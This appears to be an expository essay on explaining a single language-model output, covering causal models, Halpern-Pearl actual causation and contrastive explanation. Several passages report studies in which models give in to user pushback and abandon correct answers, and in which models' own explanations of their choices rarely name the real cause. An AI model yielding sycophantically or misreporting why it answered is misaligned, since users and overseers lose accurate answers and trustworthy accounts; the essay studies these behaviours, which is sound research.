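# Explaining a single output of a language model: causes, contrasts and incident investigation

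## One false answer, one true answer and the question between them

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Interpretability research studies the computations inside such networks to explain their outputs. Most of its findings concern kinds of behaviour over many prompts, such as how a model compares two numbers or works out which person in a sentence received a gift. Someone trying to explain a single output instead wants to know what caused one answer, usually a wrong one, that a model gave on one occasion. Researchers disagree about whether present methods can answer that question, and some doubt that it has a definite answer.

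GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found that it answered "Chicago" when they put the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front. The added sentence is true and would hardly mislead a human reader. The prompt that produced the false answer is the *failing prompt*, and the nearly identical one that the same model answered correctly is the *contrast prompt*.

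GPT-2 is old and small, but the problem persists in newer, larger models. In the same 2024 experiments, the larger LLaMA-7B gave "Chicago" only after several repetitions of the sentence. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, and it correctly named Liverpool. When they put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless letter strings before the question, it named Napoli. That is a much cruder disturbance than one short sentence. The researchers also sampled each answer with some randomness, so this pair alone does not prove that the letter strings changed the answer.

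### Three questions about the same answer

Someone who asks why GPT-2 answered "Chicago" may want to know why it makes this kind of mistake at all. An explanation of that cites *type-level causes*, which generally produce a certain kind of output across many prompts. Jiang and colleagues collected evidence about such causes from 21,919 factual prompts, each paired with a true and a false answer. Before each prompt, they added "Do not think of" and the false answer, repeated up to five times. The models then rated the false answer above the true one on a larger share of prompts, and that share kept rising with more repetitions.

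Or the person may want to know only what caused this model to produce "Chicago" on this one run. Philosophers call this a *token-level cause*, or a singular or actual cause. Here "token" means a single instance, as opposed to a type, and not a piece of text. For example, it is a type-level truth that smoking causes lung cancer, but doctors and courts who accept the same statistics can still disagree about whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer.

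One can also ask why the model erred on the failing prompt and not on the contrast prompt. Nothing that the two runs share can explain this difference. For example, GPT-2 would probably not have named a city without the words "in the city of", so they are a plausible token-level cause of "Chicago". But both prompts contain those words, so they cannot explain why the model erred on only one. The explanation depends on the *foil*, the alternative with which the questioner compares the actual answer.

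These questions are easy to confuse, and experiments show that their answers can differ widely. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave three small open models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with and without an added sentence saying that a domain expert favoured a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate at which the models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, which is very strong evidence for the type-level claim that the expert sentence causes the error. Yet the models chose the same wrong option about 22 percent of the time without the sentence, partly because they lean towards options early in the list. An investigator therefore cannot infer the cause of one wrong answer from the average, and has to check how the model answered that question without the sentence.

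The reverse also happens, when single answers change but the average hardly moves. Across four benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that nonsense text shifted the overall accuracy of GPT-5.5 by no more than 0.9 percentage points and that of GPT-5.4 by no more than 2.1. Accuracy fell sharply on some questions and rose on others, and these changes largely cancelled out. They were not just noise, because the researchers asked each question 20 times with nonsense and 20 times without, and subtracted an estimate of what chance alone would produce. A question on which one model got worse was no more likely to be one on which another did. As a generalisation about these models, "irrelevant text makes models err" would be close to false, but it could still be right about one of their answers.

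Interpretability researchers have met the same gap. They often describe a model's workings by a *circuit*, a subset of its components and connections said to carry out a computation. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, distinguish the circuit for a capability, found by averaging over a set of prompts that all require it, from the circuit for a single query. They argue that the capability circuit does not explain why the model answered a particular user in a particular way. The narrower target is also acceptable in philosophy of science. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the search for a mechanism typically starts from something that calls for explanation, which may be an event or a regular behaviour.

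Asking a model why it gave an answer is an unreliable way to find the cause. Eftekharizadeh followed each answer with a request to explain it, this time in four models. In three of them, at most 1.8 percent of the explanations attributed the choice to the expert sentence, and in the fourth 6.4 percent did. Finding the cause requires examining the computation, or at least rerunning it.

### From text to a choice of word

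The models at issue are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, and turns each into a list of numbers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, give a compact account of what happens next. At each position in the text the model keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it:

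x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of that layer's attention block, and m(l) is the contribution of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention block consists of several *attention heads*, each of which computes how much weight to give every earlier position and brings information from those positions to the current one. An MLP transforms what is already in the stream, one position at a time. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so in the Eiffel Tower case anything the word "Chicago" contributes to the final prediction must pass through them. Small GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads. Heads and MLPs are the usual *components* in interpretability work, and the numbers a component outputs on a given run are its *activations*.

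After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The *logit difference*, the score of one answer minus the score of another, therefore equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers like this measure because it compares two answers and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If the logit of "Chicago" minus the logit of "Paris" is positive, "Chicago" is the more probable of the two.

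The model's computation ends with the probabilities, and a separate step picks the token. A program can always take the most probable one, or it can *sample*, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The two procedures can tell different stories about the same change. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted the single word "and" from a half-finished piece of reasoning. The probability that the next word would be "complete" fell from 14.4 to 8.5 percent, while "significant" stayed at 12.1. In logits, the lead of "complete" over "significant" went from about +0.17 to about −0.35. A program that always takes the top word switches from one to the other, and the deletion looks decisive. A program that samples would have produced "complete" about one time in seven before the deletion and one time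 in twelve after it, and on most draws some other word entirely. (The same model, when asked, predicted that removing "and" would change nothing.)

### A system whose equations are all on file

Most people who look for the cause of a single event have little to work with. A historian cannot rerun a war without one of its battles, and an accident investigator has to infer the state of a gearbox from its fragments. Language models look much easier to investigate, and the theory of causation has a format that fits them almost exactly.

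A *structural-equation model* is a set of variables, each computed from others by a stated equation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a version suited to neural networks. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the values of the others. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the equations have exactly one solution. An *intervention* replaces a chosen variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Solving the equations again shows what would have happened after that change.

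Setting a variable differs from observing it. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the notation for setting a variable, in which "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes and that the system would not have taken on its own. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl stated their definition of an actual cause for models that allow such interventions. Activation patching, which copies an activation from the run on one prompt into the run on another, is also an intervention of this kind.

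A transformer fits the format easily because its activations are the variables and its trained weights fix the equations. Information flows only forward, so the equations have one solution for each prompt. Mueller and colleagues point out that a network's computation graph is the full causal graph from the input to a probability distribution over outputs. Geiger and colleagues add that a network's variables, unlike those of a brain or an economy, can be measured and set with perfect precision. The graph ends at the probabilities, so if a program samples the answer, the random draw must either enter the causal model as another variable or stay outside it.

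Repeating a run is just as easy. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed models to accept a false correction, saved the conversation when a model first gave in, and started separate continuations from that point. For one small Llama model they had 46 such points. The next answer was correct in 16 of the 46 cases when they kept the whole conversation, and in 42 when they replaced it with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, similarly used about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models to compare conversations in which the user pushes back with otherwise byte-identical copies that lack the one line of pushback.

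A replay can show that a line mattered without showing how. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model redid the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these behaviors. Replaying a hosted model also requires trusting the provider, which controls the weights and the prompt formatting and can change either between runs. Only people who have the weights can inspect the equations.

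Knowing a network's equations is not enough to explain its output. Geiger and colleagues grant that in an obvious sense we already have the low-level causal facts about a network, but a list of vectors and weights doesn't show a human reader why the network produced a given output. Wu and Barez count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Somebody must group all this into a few variables, and Williams and colleagues argue that no single grouping is the correct one, since different purposes call for different groupings. I think the choice starts to matter when two groupings give different causes for the same answer.

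### A network small enough to solve by hand

An experiment in *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) suggests sensible variables to use for errors like "Chicago". Llama-3 completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". When "Honda Civic, produced by Honda." came first, it answered "Japanese", which the paper classes as a hallucination. The researchers traced two competing pathways inside the model, one carrying the query and the other the irrelevant context, and concluded that the stronger one decides the answer. They then blocked the flow from the context at two layers in 1,000 cases where the context had determined the answer. The answer went back to one based on the query in only 465 of them, so the general account still leaves much unexplained about any single case.

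A toy network with five variables captures the contest. S is 1 if a misleading cue is present in the prompt and 0 if it is not. R is the strength with which the network recalls the correct answer, and takes the value 1 or 3. The remaining variables follow from these two:

- A = S
- B = S(1 − A)
- D = 2A + 2B − R

Component A passes the cue on. B is a backup that reads the same cue but acts only if A is inactive. Cheng and colleagues' account does not include B. D represents the logit difference between the false answer and the true one. The network gives the false answer when D is above 0 and the true answer otherwise, with no sampling.

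| Run | S | R | A | B | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |
| First contrast prompt (no cue) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | true |
| Second contrast prompt (stronger recall) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | true |

The no-cue prompt matches the Eiffel Tower question without the sentence about Chicago. The stronger-recall prompt keeps the misleading cue, but something else in its wording, perhaps a further hint at the true answer, raises R from 1 to 3. B is 0 in every row because A is already active when the cue is present, and B has nothing to pass on when the cue is absent.

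We can intervene on the no-cue run by setting A to 1 by hand. S stays at 0 because it does not depend on A. B is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0 and D becomes 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the network gives the false answer even though the prompt contains no cue.

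## Structural-equation theories: a single output has definite causes

Setting A to 1 on the no-cue run was enough to produce the false answer, but setting A to 0 on the failing run does not remove it. With A inactive, B passes on the cue instead, so D is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 and the network still answers falsely. On the actual failing run, however, A carried the cue's entire contribution to D, and B carried none of it. Most people would say that A caused the error.

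Philosophers have worked on cases with this structure since the 1970s. The most developed result is a definition of causation that anyone can apply step by step to a set of equations. If that definition or a similar one is right, "what caused this output?" has a true answer for every network whose equations we have, even when nobody has the computing time to find it.

### The trouble with "but for"

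The usual starting point is the theory David Lewis published in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes it, an event e *causally depends* on an event c if e would not have occurred without c. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. To imagine the absence of c, Lewis keeps the past as it was and follows the consequences forward, without reasoning back to what would have prevented c. Intervening on a network does this automatically.

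The two contrast prompts show that two facts about the failing run, S = 1 and R = 1, pass the test. A = 1 fails it because of the backup. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it without that cause.

Lewis illustrated this problem with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. Had she not taken aim, the partner would have fired, so the death does not depend on her aiming. Lewis replied that a cause needs only a chain of events leading to the effect, in which each event depends on the one before. The bullet in flight depends on her aiming, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the partner has given up. The same reply works for A. Put a variable M between A and D to carry A's signal, so that M = 2A and D = M + 2B − R. M depends on A. If M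 alone is set to 0, A is still 1, B is still 0 and D is −1, so the false answer depends on M.

Chains of dependence fail to identify the cause when nothing cuts off the backup until the effect has occurred. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's, just as well aimed, flies through the space where the bottle stood. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's would have shattered the bottle anyway. Lewis later proposed that a cause influences whether, when or how the effect occurs. This picks out Suzy's throw, since small changes to it alter the shattering and small changes to Billy's do not. But on that theory, December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February is also a cause of the fire, which few people accept.

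*Overdetermination* is the other classic difficulty. If B's equation is changed to B = S, B no longer depends on A, so both components are active on the failing prompt and D is 3. Removing either one leaves D at 1, and the network still answers falsely. Neither component made a difference alone, although removing both would lower D to −1. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people have no clear judgement about them. Someone debugging a network will find that harder to accept, because they need to know whether to repair A, B or both.

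### Holding the backup still

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl kept Lewis's question but let the investigator ask it under altered circumstances. They published a definition in 2001 and corrected it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. All three definitions start from a structural-equation model and a *context*, the conditions set outside the model. In the toy network, the context is the text of the prompt, which fixes S and R.

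Under the 2015 definition, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the modified one, a fact or set of facts X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that setting X to x′ while holding every variable in W at its actual value removes the outcome.
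- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant details from causes. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2 is the main condition, and when W is empty, it is the but-for test. Otherwise, it tests whether changing X would have made a difference if the variables in W had kept their actual values.

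| Fact on the failing run | Change | Held at its actual value | New D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | S to 0 | nothing | −1 | true |
| R = 1 | R to 3 | nothing | −1 | true |
| A = 1 | A to 0 | nothing | 1 | false |
| A = 1 | A to 0 | B = 0 | −1 | true |
| B = 0 | B to 1 | any choice | 3 | false |

S = 1 and R = 1 are but-for causes. A = 1 is also a cause, because the false answer depends on A when B is held at its actual value of 0. B = 0 is not a cause, because changing B to 1, its only other possible value, pushes D further towards the false answer whatever else we hold fixed.

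The rock-throwing case works the same way once the model has separate variables for throwing and hitting. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. Suzy's rock did hit, so Billy's missed. If we hold that miss fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whatever we hold fixed, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle if he doesn't throw.

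The earlier versions have the same AC1 and AC3 but a looser AC2. In 2001 Halpern and Pearl let the investigator set the variables in W to any values, not just their actual ones. This change alone would make Billy's throw a cause, because it matters if we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. They therefore also required X to be sufficient. With X at its actual value and W at its imagined values, the outcome must still occur, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because his rock actually missed, and if it misses while Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole.

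Hopkins and Pearl then found a case that the 2001 version gets wrong. A loads B's gun, but B never fires it. C loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the investigator may imagine that B fired and C did not. The 2005 version requires the outcome to occur even when we make only some of the imagined changes. If C doesn't fire and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause. The 2015 version needs no sufficiency clause, because it allows the investigator to freeze variables only at their actual values.

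All three definitions give the same causes for the original toy network but differ on the overdetermined variant, where A and B are both active. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, A = 1 and B = 1 are each causes, since we may imagine the other switched off. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause by itself, but the pair is, and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern thinks this may be an advantage, since it separates a fire that lightning or a match could have started alone from one that needed both. He also proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the older two, so the definitions differ less than they appear to.

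Structural-equation theories give the best argument that a single output has definite causes. Given the equations, the variables and the prompt, each candidate either meets conditions AC1 to AC3 or doesn't. The answer doesn't depend on whether other prompts show the same pattern or whether anyone finds the result surprising. Halpern and Pearl designed the method to find the causes of one event from general knowledge of how things work, and a transformer's equations supply all of that knowledge.

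Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful. He does show that anything that passes the but-for test counts as a cause under all three versions of his definition, so the disputes concern redundant components such as A, not S or R.

### Degrees of responsibility and normality

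The 2001 definition seems too blunt, because it counts a winning voter in an 11–0 election as a cause of the result just as much as one in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a *degree of responsibility* equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the given fact. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and every winning voter has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. The measure suits networks with redundant parts. In the overdetermined toy network, A and B have responsibility 1/2 each, and ten components that could each produce the false answer alone would have 1/10 each.

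Chockler and Halpern's measure also fits some evidence about how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a game of counting triangles, and that the measure predicted participants' judgements more accurately than either a simple counterfactual model or one based on how far off each player's count was.

Responsibility depends on what happened, regardless of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as an agent's expected responsibility given what it knows. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has blame 1/10.

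*Normality* is a way to choose among causes that all satisfy the conditions. If a gardener fails to water some flowers and they die, their death depends on his omission and equally on the Queen's, since she could have watered them too. People name the gardener because watering was his job. Lewis held that both omissions are causes and that only one is worth mentioning. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded instead that the equations alone do not settle what counts as a cause, and added a theory of defaults. He and Christopher Hitchcock later ranked possible situations by how normal they are and, when applying AC2, ignored any that are less normal than the actual one.

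For a gardener, "normal" can mean what he usually does or what he ought to do. The components of a network, such as attention heads, have no duties, so for them "normal" can only mean what is usual over some set of prompts, which someone has to choose. A judgement that uses a normality ranking therefore depends on that set of prompts, even though it was meant to be about a single run.

### An explanation depends on what the asker knows

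Halpern and Pearl distinguish a cause from an explanation, which has to add something to what the asker already knows. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, restate a formal version. Let K be the set of contexts that the asker considers possible. Then X = x explains an outcome relative to K if:

- in every context in K where X = x and the outcome both hold, some element of X = x is an actual cause or part of one;
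- setting X to x would produce the outcome in every context in K;
- no smaller set of facts would do;
- X = x and the outcome hold together in at least one context in K.

Someone may know the toy network's equations and that recall was weak (R = 1), but not whether the prompt contained the cue. For this person, S = 1 is an explanation, because setting S to 1 gives the false answer in both contexts they consider possible. R = 1 is not, because the answer could still have been true if the cue was absent. For someone who has seen the cue but doesn't know how strong recall was, R = 1 is an explanation and S = 1 is not. For someone who knows neither fact, the explanation must include both.

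The causes are the same throughout. This helps explain how two engineers can give different accounts of one wrong answer without either being mistaken about the network. One may take the misleading sentence for granted and want to know why recall was weak.

### Finding actual causes by computer

A model with five variables can be solved by hand, but the search grows quickly. With n variables, there are about 3ⁿ combinations, because each variable can be part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one takes a long time. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. Allowing causes with several parts makes the problem complete for a somewhat harder class,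 D₁ᴾ, because the investigator must also show that no smaller set would do. The problem is harder still under the older definitions, Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the 2001 version and D₂ᴾ-complete for the 2005 version. Under both, even checking a proposed set of changes requires testing the sufficiency clause on every subset.

To test one attention head in small GPT-2 with every possible subset of the other 143 heads and 12 MLPs frozen, an investigator would have to consider 2¹⁵⁵ cases, or about 4.6 × 10⁴⁶, before choosing what value to give the head. This is the worst case. One successful choice of W is enough to show that a component is a cause, but ruling a component out can require checking every choice, unless the structure of the network allows a shortcut, as it did for B.

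The earliest practical methods avoid the problem by ignoring the inside of the network. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called ReX that treats a whole classifier as one variable computed from the pixels. Each pixel is either visible or masked. An explanation is a smallest set of pixels that still gives the original label when everything else is masked. An exact search is intractable, so ReX divides the image into four rectangles and tests which combinations preserve the label. It scores each rectangle for responsibility and subdivides the ones that matter. After repeating this from 20 random starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and unmasks them in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until the label returns.

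This takes about six seconds per image. On a standard set of ImageNet photographs, the explanations cover an average of 3.3 percent of the image for the classifier ResNet50, 2.9 percent for ConvNeXt and 16.9 percent for a vision transformer. One photograph of a starfish yielded four separate explanations, each enough for the label, so the input overdetermined the label. Adding evidence can also undo a result. Kelly and Chockler found a patch of a ladybird photograph that ResNet50 labelled correctly, but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a young newt. Because these causal models treat the whole classifier as one variable, nothing in them corresponds to A or B. They can identify which part of the input was enough for the label, but not how the classifier got from that part to the label.

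*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) presents an algorithm that computes every minimal cause under the 2015 definition exactly, with a proof that it misses none. The inputs are yes-or-no features that influence one another through known equations, and the network turns them into a score. To avoid trying each case separately, the algorithm leaves some variables undecided between "frozen" and "free" and calculates the highest and lowest score the network could then give. If the whole range preserves the outcome, the algorithm discards all those cases at once. If the whole range changes the outcome, it has found a cause. Otherwise it decides one more variable and repeats the calculation.

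One of their examples has the same pattern as A and B. A bank's network rates a loan applicant as high risk. Removing the applicant's negative cashflow doesn't change the rating, because in this applicant's circumstances the removal causes unsecured exposure to appear, which keeps the rating high. But if unsecured exposure is kept absent, as it actually was, removing the negative cashflow lowers the rating. Negative cashflow is therefore a cause that the but-for test would miss.

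The main tests used a network with hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 32 units and a time limit of 180 seconds. The algorithm finished every run with up to 28 input variables, where there are as many as 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations to consider. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them timed out at 34 or more. Plain enumeration already failed at 22. Network size mattered much less than the number of variables. With ten input variables, increasing the number of hidden units from 96 to 8,160 barely affected the running time.

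Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7 percent had several minimal causes, 13.0 percent had exactly one and 18.3 percent had none. The researchers counted the outcome as changed only if the score moved by more than 0.3. In the runs with no cause, no combination of inputs moved it that far, so these runs are not failures of the definition. The runs with several causes matter more to anyone looking for *the* cause of an output, because they were the majority even in these small systems.

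The equations linking the inputs mattered too. In a case study, Strobel and colleagues trained a network to flag households in the US food-assistance programme for benefit-error reviews. When they ignored how the features depend on one another, the median number of causes per flagged household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 percent of the reported causes were spurious. The method looks for causes only among the input features, not among the network's internal components.

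Mechanistic Validity's *Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, part of an online framework for evaluating interpretability claims, proposes a test of this kind to determine which components of a language model caused its output on each prompt. The test would be useful because an average effect can hide differences between prompts. An attention head with an average effect of 0.5 over 100 prompts might contribute moderately to all of them, or determine the output on half and do nothing on the rest. In May 2026 the page still described the test's script as a stub awaiting implementation.

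The version of AC2 on that page also needs repair. It lets the investigator set other components to any values, as in 2001, but leaves out the sufficiency clause. In the toy network, B = 0 would then count as a cause of the false answer, because setting B to 1, A to 0 and R to 3 makes D equal −1. But the changes to A and R would produce the true answer without the change to B. Almost any idle component could count as a cause by this standard.

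### Objections to the definition

The most common objection is that the verdicts depend on the choice of variables. Suppose an investigator has not identified B as a separate component of the toy network and writes D = 2A + 2S(1 − A) − R. This equation is correct for every prompt and every setting of A, but it has no B to hold at 0. With A set to 0, D is 1 whether or not we freeze S and R, so A = 1 is no longer a cause under the 2015 definition. It is still a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, because we may imagine S = 0 while A stays at 1. Another investigator might treat A and B as one component, C = A + B. Then C = 1 is a but-for cause and the preemption disappears.

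Halpern and Pearl accept this and consider it an advantage, because they think the argument should be about which model better represents what we want to reason about. That is a fair reply when the models disagree about the world, but all three descriptions of the toy network give the same output for every prompt. Choosing the most detailed description doesn't solve the problem. For a transformer, that description has every activation as a separate variable, so its causes would be individual numbers or huge sets of them, and we would again have to decide how to group them. Adding detail can also change the verdict again. Halpern shows that if we add variables recording whether lightning, a match or both started a fire, the lightning turns from part of a cause into a cause. The definition therefore gives definite causes only for a prompt *and a list of variables*, so a report of the causes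 is incomplete without that list.

A deeper objection concerns holding B at 0, the step that made A count as a cause. Suppose an engineer flips a railway switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Hardly anyone would say that the flip caused the arrival. But if the causal model has a variable for each track, we can hold "the train was not on the left track" at its actual value and undo the flip, just as we held B at 0. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. An attention head that only determined which of two later heads carried the cue would count as a cause for the same reason. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the failure is one of principle, because the strategy that lets counterfactual accounts handle preemption and overdetermination also gives the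 wrong result for switches. They offer a rival analysis that they say handles all of these cases.

Halpern replies that a train on neither track is abnormal, so a normality ranking excludes that situation. But this may exclude too much. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, the 2015 definition needs a situation in which Billy throws accurately, nothing gets in the way, and his rock still misses. Chockler and Halpern mention that one may not want to allow this situation. Likewise, the toy network never produces S = 1, A = 0 and B = 0 on its own, because those values break B's equation. A strict ranking would remove both A and the railway switch from the list of causes, while a lenient one would keep both.

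Hall and Hitchcock make a related point with cases that have similar equations but seem to call for different verdicts. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, although the would-be assassin has changed his mind and added no poison. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and both conditions hold. A forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match, and both happen. The equations match exactly, yet most people would call the match a cause of the fire and deny that the antidote saved the man. No definition based only on the equations can separate the two cases, which is why Halpern added normality. The objection has less force for networks, because few people have firm intuitions about whether an attention head "really" caused something. But without such intuitions, we also lose the main evidence philosophers use to test definitions, so there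 is no shared judgement to decide between two definitions that disagree about a head.

Researchers have proposed many definitions. Kelly and Chockler cite nine works on the subject from 2001 to 2021, including one by Sander Beckers, who has also proposed a definition with Joost Vennekens. An investigator can at least check whether a finding is a but-for cause. If it isn't, the report should name the definition used and the variables held fixed.

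The complaint that too many things count as causes is more serious for real networks than for the toy one. On the toy network's failing run, four of the five variables qualify (S, R, A and, trivially, D), even though A and S can each take only two values. A real activation is a list of hundreds of numbers, and AC2 requires only that *some* alternative value remove the outcome. Nearly any head that writes to the residual stream at the final position could change the answer from "Chicago" if we made its output large enough and pointed it towards "Paris". Unless the investigator limits the values a component may take, almost every component becomes a but-for cause of almost every answer.

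Halpern and Pearl's definition requires the modeller to state each variable's possible values but includes no guidance on choosing them. One natural limit is to allow only values that the component has in some comparison run. In the toy network, A is 0 in the no-cue run, so A = 1 is a cause of the false answer under that comparison. A is still 1 in the stronger-recall run, so it is not a cause when that run is the comparison.

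## Contrastive explanation: the answer depends on the comparison

The verdict on A depended on which run supplied its alternative value. Many philosophers of explanation would expect this, because they hold that a why-question has no complete answer until the person asking it specifies a foil, the alternative outcome to compare with what happened.

Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells a well-known example in which a priest asked the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly.

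Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, gave why-questions the general form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?" X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that people rarely state because the context makes it obvious. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than some other fruit.

With some contrast classes, a why-question has no answer. Paresis is a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in some of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, his untreated syphilis explains it. If she then learns that every member of his country club has untreated syphilis, and asks why he is the only member with paresis, his syphilis doesn't explain the difference, even though it caused the disease.

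Van Fraassen found it harder to say when an answer favours P over the alternatives. Bengt Hansson had proposed that A is a good answer if it makes P more probable than the average member of the contrast class. But nearly everyone recovers from a cold whether or not they take vitamin C, so by this test taking the vitamin would explain the recovery. A good answer also has to cite something relevant, which for a network's output means a cause.

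### A cause with no counterpart

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, proposed that an answer must cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the comparison case. If Smith contracted paresis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones did not have syphilis. If last year was wet, a drought explains why India had a famine this year and not last year. It doesn't explain why India had a famine and an equally dry neighbour did not, though India's lack of food reserves might.

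Lewis had suggested a different test: the explanation must cite a cause of the event that would not have caused the foil if the foil had occurred. Lipton objects that this test is too easy to pass when the two events belong to separate cases. Smith's syphilis could never have caused Jones's paresis, so citing it would pass the test even if both men had syphilis. Lewis's test would likewise let the words "in the city of", which both prompts contain, explain why GPT-2 erred on only one of them. Lipton's condition excludes such shared causes.

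Lipton thinks Jones is only a stand-in for Smith as he would have been without paresis, which nobody can observe. Language models allow a closer comparison, because the same weights process both prompts. If the answers differ, the cause is either the difference in the text or chance.

The foil also makes the question more definite. If someone asks what would have been different had the toy network answered truthfully, there are two simple possibilities, S = 0 and R = 3. With the no-cue prompt as the foil, R stays at 1 and only S differs, while with the stronger-recall prompt, S stays at 1 and only R differs. Lipton notes that a foil holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. In a transformer, attention heads read only from the current and earlier positions, so the two runs share every activation before the first differing token, and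 those activations cannot explain the difference.

Lipton's example of a smoking car shows why contrastive explanation suits diagnosis. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A full list of the smoke's causes would not help much, because many of them also make the car run, and removing one of those would stop the engine.

### "Rather than" and "but"

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) expresses these ideas using structural-equation models and distinguishes two kinds of question. A *counterfactual* question, "why P rather than Q?", compares what happened with something that did not happen in the same case. A *bi-factual* question, "why P here but Q there?", compares two things that happened in different cases.

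Researchers who measure the logit difference between "Chicago" and "Paris" on one prompt are studying a counterfactual question, because the two words compete for the same place in the same run. The question "Why a false answer on this prompt but a true one on a nearly identical prompt?" is bi-factual. In 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although people did ask them. In a study of AI-assisted diagnosis in intensive care, some clinicians wanted to see past patients who presented similarly but did not necessarily have the same diagnosis.

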